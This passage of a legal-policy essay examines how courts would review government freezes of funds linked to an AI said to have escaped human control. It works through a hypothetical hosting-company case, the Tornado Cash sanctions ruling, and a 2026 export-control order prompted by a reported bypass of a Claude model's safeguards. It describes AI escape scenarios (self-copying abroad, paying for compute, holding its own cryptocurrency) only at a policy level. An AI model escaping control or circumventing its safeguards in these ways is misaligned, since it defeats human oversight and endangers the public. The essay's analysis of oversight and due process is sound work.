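The owners would still do better if the government had to prove an escape instead of a risk of one. An escape should leave traces, such as copied files or unauthorized payments, and the owners can ask to see them. If the statute also covered systems that *might* escape, officials could cite the model's unpredictability whenever the evidence of an actual escape was weak. The statute would also need to define "human control", because an official could describe an AI's refusal to follow an order as a loss of control even if the AI was doing what its maker intended.

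### Should deference depend on expertise?

In August 2026 Tuli proposed a rule for such cases in Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, using Lin's March injunction as the main example. The aim is to reconcile *Trump v. Hawaii*, in which the Supreme Court deferred to a security rationale, with the census case, in which it rejected a contrived explanation. A judge would ask three questions:

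- Is the measure an operational judgment, such as which software to use in a weapons system, or a legal sanction?
- Does the security reason fit the consequences the government has imposed?
- Does the record support the stated reason or contradict it?

Under the approach Tuli defends, courts would defer heavily to operational judgments but review a sanction for pretext when the record contradicts the government's reason for it. One objection is that judges cannot assess military risks, and that an administration's opponents can always accuse it of bad faith. Tuli answers that judges routinely compare explanations with records. They would still stay out of decisions such as who may see classified information, where *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) calls for strong deference.

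Hegseth's order to private companies is easy to classify under the proposal. Forbidding a contractor to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military is a sanction, and nobody defended it in court. The section 4713 designation is harder to classify. It removes Claude from military systems, which looks operational, but it also labels Anthropic a security risk and stops contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Lin and Katsas could both apply the test and still disagree about the designation.

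A freeze is plainly a legal sanction, so the hosting company would qualify for closer review. That would help if officials had posted insults or written a memo after announcing the result. More careful officials would leave less evidence of this kind, and the owners would find it harder to contradict them because AI is opaque. The test would also catch few honest mistakes, because a finding can be sincere and consistent with everything in the file but still wrong.

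The idea in the article's title suggests a stronger test than its three questions do. If courts defer to officials because of their expertise, judges can require proof that experts examined the problem. Lin applied part of this test when she objected that the wrong official had written the risk assessment. In the hosting company's case, a judge could ask whether government engineers had inspected the servers, what they had concluded, and whether the official who ordered the freeze had read their report. The judge would not have to decide how dangerous the AI was, and the answers would reveal a careless finding as well as a dishonest one.

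## An AI freeze order taken through the courts

The Pentagon did not freeze Anthropic's bank accounts, so neither court had to decide how long a company can go without access to its money while judges examine a claim about its AI. The hosting company in the hypothetical case below would need a ruling within days. Its chances depend on which law the government uses, so the case covers IEEPA first and then a new domestic statute.

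### The invented case

This example is hypothetical. On a Monday in September, the president announces that an AI agent has escaped human control, copied itself to computers in three countries and started paying for those computers from twelve accounts. The Treasury freezes all twelve accounts that afternoon. Five hold cryptocurrency, and nobody claims them. The other seven belong to a hosting company and its two customers, one American and one Canadian. The company has forty employees, spends $500,000 a month and has $900,000 in its frozen accounts. Its owner is running for governor against an ally of the president, and the election is fifty days away.

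The finding is false. The American customer built the agent to rent extra computers from other providers when demand rises and pay for them automatically. Officials noticed a program buying computing power around the world at three in the morning, and either misread what it was doing or saw a chance to hurt the owner. The company can stop the program with one command.

The political part of the example is plausible. After the 2020 election, one of Donald Trump's lawyers urged him to seize voting machines under IEEPA, and Goitein writes that Trump seriously considered it. IEEPA's strict conditions for confiscating property would have been an obstacle, but they do not apply to a freeze.

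### Under IEEPA, the government needs a foreigner

The president declares an emergency and says the threat comes from the copies running abroad. Most American judges would not test that declaration, so the company's lawyers start with IEEPA's requirement that a foreigner have an interest in each account.

The American customer could win on this point if no foreigner has a stake in its money. The hosting company has a weaker argument because the Canadian customer paid $40,000 in advance, and the company owes it either the service or a refund. Treasury regulations count debts and contracts as property, and courts have read "interest" broadly since the *Global Relief* case. The government would argue that the $40,000 gives a foreigner an interest in the whole account. The company would ask the judge to limit the freeze to $40,000, which seems fairer, but the statute's phrase "any interest" favors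 the government.

The Treasury might also try to sanction the AI itself and block all its property. A court considered a similar move in a case about software that nobody could control.

### Van Loon and the Tornado Cash code

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, a set of programs that hide where digital money came from. It runs on Ethereum, a network that records every payment publicly. To break the trail, a user deposits, say, 100 Ether (the network's currency) in a pool with other people's deposits, gets a password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 Ether to a new address. The programs, known as smart contracts, handle this automatically. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pool contracts, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to alter or remove them.

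North Korean hackers, who had stolen almost $1 billion, laundered money through Tornado Cash to help pay for weapons programs. OFAC put Tornado Cash on the sanctions list in August 2022. Six users sued, including one who had used it to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers. They lost in the trial court.

The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on November 26, 2024. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, held that IEEPA lets the government block only "property", which must be capable of being owned. Nobody could own the pool contracts, because nobody could control them or stop anyone else from using them. The Treasury pointed to its own definition of property, which includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever". Willett gave that definition no special deference and thought the code fell outside it anyway. He called the government's worries about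 foreign money launderers "undeniably legitimate" and left it to Congress to update the law.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list instead of appealing, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). The US Treasury Department's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court in Texas dates the removal to March 21, 2025, 31 months after the first designation. The government hoped this would end the case without a judgment, but the trial judge ruled against the Treasury because it had not promised to leave Tornado Cash alone in future. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* quotes his reasoning that the dispute was "capable of repetition while evading review". A parallel appeal in another circuit ended without a decision, as The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to an end* reports, so Willett's reading binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana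 and Mississippi.

The ruling would not unfreeze the hosting company's accounts, since Willett named money as an obvious example of property. It might stop the Treasury from sanctioning an AI model whose copies had spread to thousands of computers and that nobody could recall. But such a model would differ from the pool contracts, which no single person could shut down, because each copy runs on a machine that somebody owns and can unplug. The model's developer may also hold a copyright in it, and Willett distinguished the pool contracts from copyrights.

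*Van Loon* also creates a problem for the government. IEEPA requires a foreign person with an interest in the property, but the government's main claim is that no person controls the AI. Stronger evidence that the system acts alone may make it harder for officials to say which foreigner the money belongs to. They would probably point to foreign accomplices, or to foreign victims whose money the AI had stolen.

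A sanction also works only through people who obey it. The pool contracts kept running after the designation, and Willett noted that the North Korean hackers could still get their money out. If a real runaway AI held the passwords to its own cryptocurrency, a freeze would stop exchanges and law-abiding computer suppliers from dealing with it, but would not lock the money. The hosting company keeps its money in a bank, so the same order would stop the company completely.

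### The first year in court

The company and both customers can sue because the government is holding their money. The AI cannot sue, whether or not it has escaped. People whom the government has not sanctioned may also be able to sue, as the six Tornado Cash users did. A third customer that could no longer lawfully use the company's servers might sue, and it could pay its lawyers without an OFAC license.

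They would sue in an ordinary federal trial court. If the company has an office in the western states, it should file there, because the *Al Haramain* ruling on warrants binds those courts.

On the first day, the company should send OFAC its server logs and offer to demonstrate the shutdown command, so that officials cannot later object that this evidence is outside the record. The government would probably keep secret how it linked the twelve accounts, especially if it used intercepted messages or a source inside an exchange. It has less reason to hide whether the program stops on command, because the program runs on the company's own machines.

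To get a preliminary injunction, the company must show that it is likely to win, that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor it. It can easily prove the harm, but the balance is harder to show. The D.C. Circuit put the military's needs ahead of Anthropic's losses when it refused to suspend the designation, and a judge who thought an AI might have escaped human control would be at least as cautious.

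The company would do better to ask for limited payments from the frozen account than for the release of all the money. It could propose that the bank pay wages, electricity and legal fees to named people and companies, while a monitor checks each payment. An escaped AI could not rent computers that way, which answers the government's main objection. OFAC can allow such payments by license, and a judge may be willing to order them when releasing the whole account seems too risky.

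The owner would also argue that the finding is a pretext for hurting a political opponent. The five unclaimed accounts help the government here, because officials can say they applied the same criteria to all twelve. The company's lawyers should ask what those criteria were, and whether other companies' programs met them without having their funds frozen.

The table gives a rough forecast, based on the pace of the earlier cases.

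| | In court under IEEPA | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The company asks for an emergency order, and the judge gives the government several days to reply | Card payments and payroll fail, and news reports link the company to an escaped AI |
| Day 30 | The judge may have ruled on interim relief, most likely allowing wages and some legal fees | Large customers have left, and the election is less than three weeks away |
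| Day 365 | The judge may have found the record too thin and told the Treasury to reconsider | The company has probably closed, and the owner has fought the election as the man with the runaway AI |

A challenger can win early, as Xiaomi and Anthropic did, but neither asked a judge to release money. KindHearts waited more than a year just for OFAC to answer its first letter.

### A new domestic statute

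Suppose instead that Congress passed a law with this sentence: "Whenever the Secretary of Commerce determines that an AI system is operating outside human control, the Secretary may freeze any funds available to it." The wording is invented, but it resembles laws that Congress has written.

The company would lose its argument about foreign interests because the law does not require a foreign interest. The law's phrase "whenever the Secretary determines" would encourage a judge to defer, and "available to it" would cover any account that a program can draw on, even with the owner's permission. The company's one advantage would be that the secretary runs an agency, so a judge could apply arbitrary-and-capricious review unless Congress had ruled that out.

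Congress has ruled out judicial review for export controls. In June 2026 the government used those controls in an emergency over AI, and the episode gives some idea of how the new statute might work.

### The export-control order of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before the company gave any foreign person access to them, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

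Commerce cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets officials require a license when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter covered foreigners from every country, though the regulation covers only those countries. Mayer Brown points out that under three official opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, remote use of software was not an export. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

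The government published no reasons at first. Letters of this kind are normally private, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but Bloomberg obtained and published this one on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not say which military intelligence uses the models would enable.

The public therefore had to rely on competing accounts. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government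 had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration that used the technique to find a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find them too, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one with similar abilities. Press reports collected in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) added that the National Security Agency had verified the technique and that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used one of the models.

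These accounts conflict on whether the technique gave attackers anything they could not already get from other models, which independent engineers could have tested. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

On June 26, Commerce exempted some trusted partners that wanted to use Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), when the order had been in force for eighteen days.

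Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer whose product ran on Fable and which has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion alleged that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later the government lifted the controls, which allowed it to argue that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could answer, as the Tornado Cash users did, that officials might do the same thing again.

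A larger obstacle for Legion was that section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts almost everything Commerce does under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. Legion therefore could not use the ordinary test that Xiaomi and Anthropic used against the Pentagon. A challenger can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the statute, though courts usually require a clear violation for the second claim. Legion had a reasonable argument about whether remote use of a model is an "export," because a judge could answer that legal question without learning anything about the flaw in Fable. But a false claim about the flaw itself would have been very hard to challenge.

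If Congress copied section 4821 into an AI freeze law, the hosting company would lose its most useful kind of review. The company's evidence that the program stops on command would matter mainly if the owner could show that officials had punished him for running for office.

### What has been proposed

The June dispute added to calls for a better law. A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the order, his company asked for a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards and a defined procedure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that AI companies will otherwise have to keep guessing which old law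 officials will use next.

These proposals concern the release of models, and none covers freezing an AI's money. They also don't specify which court would hear a challenge, how closely it would examine the finding or how soon it would have to rule, and no other published proposal for emergency powers over AI appears to do so either. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration's framework for reviewing new models was still secret in mid-October.

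### The case for deference

A government facing a real AI escape would have good reasons to want judges not to intervene. Software can move money in seconds, while even a fast judge needs days to rule. Government laboratories and intelligence agencies may know things about the system that a judge cannot easily understand. An escaped AI could also read public court filings and learn how investigators had found it.

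The strongest reason is that the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If a judge wrongly leaves the hosting company's account frozen, forty people may lose their jobs, but the government can pay compensation later. A real runaway system whose money was wrongly released might rent enough computers to spread beyond anyone's reach, and no later ruling could reverse that.

The need for speed justifies freezing assets before a hearing, as even the judges who ruled for the charities accepted, but it does not justify making an owner wait three months for one. Judges can seal filings that would reveal how investigators work. Expertise deserves respect when experts have examined the problem, but an official can announce that an AI has escaped without asking an engineer to inspect the servers.

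The argument about consequences is harder to answer and would persuade many judges, but it depends on the money mattering to the AI. As the Tornado Cash case showed, a freeze restricts honest users much more than a system that holds its own cryptocurrency. Compensation also cannot give the owner another election. False alarms create a safety risk too, because companies that have seen the government freeze a competitor's accounts may stop reporting strange behavior in their own systems.

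### Counting the mistakes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the share of findings that are genuine. Suppose the government makes 100 findings of AI loss of control, 80 genuine and 20 false. Under a lenient test, a judge upholds 95% of the genuine findings and 90% of the false ones. Under a strict test, the judge upholds 80% of the genuine findings and 25% of the false ones. If a neutral engineer inspects the system before the judge applies the strict test, the judge upholds 95% of the genuine findings and still only 25% of the false ones.

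| Test | Genuine findings upheld | Genuine findings rejected | False findings upheld | False findings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 76 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Strict | 64 | 16 | 5 | 15 |
| Strict, with inspection | 76 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

The strict test results in 13 fewer wrongful freezes than the lenient test but releases money to 12 more runaway systems. If one wrongful release does ten times as much harm as one wrongful freeze, total harm is 58 units under the lenient test (4 × 10 + 18) and 165 under the strict test (16 × 10 + 5), so deference is clearly better on these numbers.

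Now suppose officials have started to use the power against opponents, so only 20 of the 100 findings are genuine. The lenient test upholds 72 false findings and rejects 1 genuine one, for a total harm of 82. The strict test upholds 20 false findings and rejects 4 genuine ones, for a total harm of 60. The strict test is now better, even though a wrongful release is still ten times as bad as a wrongful freeze.

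Nobody knows the real share in advance. A power that officials rarely use may deserve more trust. Evans notes that the committee that screens foreign takeovers of American companies blocked only five deals between 1975 and 2018, and he thinks all five involved genuine security interests. But the test can change the share, because officials who know that courts uphold 90% of false findings have less reason to avoid making them.

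The third row of the table matters most to legislators, because an inspection lets the judge reject false findings without releasing money to more runaway systems. A real inspection would be less reliable than the one in the example, particularly if copies of the system were running where the engineer could not look, but even a mediocre inspection would probably work better than having a judge read memos.

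### Safeguards

The most valuable safeguard would be a short deadline for going to court. The government could freeze an account at once, but the freeze would lapse after, say, seven days unless a judge confirmed it. Federal courts already follow a similar rule in ordinary lawsuits, where an emergency order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within fourteen days. The owner would need a chance to speak at the confirmation hearing, because a judge who heard only the government would probably approve almost everything.

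The deadline would be much less useful without a written finding. Officials should have to state within a day which system escaped, what it did, how they know, why they connect each account to it and whether they asked the operator to switch it off. In the Anthropic case, the government's record, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim", helped the judge see what was missing. A written finding also makes it harder for officials to change their explanation later. Officials could give the secret parts to the judge and a summary to the owner.

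The government should also carry the burden of proof. Under ordinary review the owner has to show that the agency acted unreasonably, and with an opaque AI system that can mean proving that a hidden danger does not exist. A fairer rule would require the government to show that an escape probably happened and that the frozen account was paying for it. The standard could rise with time, so that reasonable suspicion might be enough in the first week, when officials know little, but not in the third month.

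Judges would need technical help to apply that standard. Federal courts can already appoint their own experts, and Congress could create a small pool of engineers with security clearances to help with technical evidence, as special advocates in Britain help with secret legal arguments. Neutral experts would be hard to find because many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies that compete with the target or invest in it. Amazon, reportedly the source of the warning about Fable, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The law should require experts to disclose such ties and should let either side object.

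Under these rules, the invented case could end in the second week. The Treasury freezes the accounts on Monday and delivers its finding on Tuesday. On Thursday a cleared engineer watches the company stop the program and checks its logs for unexplained copies. The judge hears both sides the following Monday and releases the company's accounts but keeps the five unclaimed ones frozen. The company misses one payroll at most, and the owner has six weeks of campaigning left. If the engineer finds copies that the company cannot explain, the freeze continues and the judge has a much better reason for it.

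Automatic expiry would protect owners who cannot afford a lawyer. Congress should also let courts rule after the government lifts a freeze. Otherwise officials could avoid a ruling by releasing an account the day before each hearing. The Treasury tried to avoid a ruling when it removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list.

Compensation would help a company that survived, and it might make officials check their evidence before acting. It could also make them hesitate during a real escape. Congress could reduce that risk by paying owners from general public funds and protecting individual officials who acted in good faith. The amount should cover lost business as well as interest on the frozen money, because interest on $900,000 would be small compared with the loss of the company.

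The best-known proposal for reforming emergency powers is to require approval by Congress. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2019, would end an emergency after thirty days unless Congress voted to continue it. Goitein reports that House leaders have blocked even the votes that the National Emergencies Act is supposed to guarantee. Under Lee's bill, blocking the vote would end the emergency. But the 2019 bill excluded most emergencies declared under IEEPA, so it would not have covered the freeze in this example. A vote after thirty days would also come too late to save the company's customers. Congress would be voting on whether the country faced an AI emergency, so a majority could sincerely vote yes without asking why the list of accounts included a candidate's firm.
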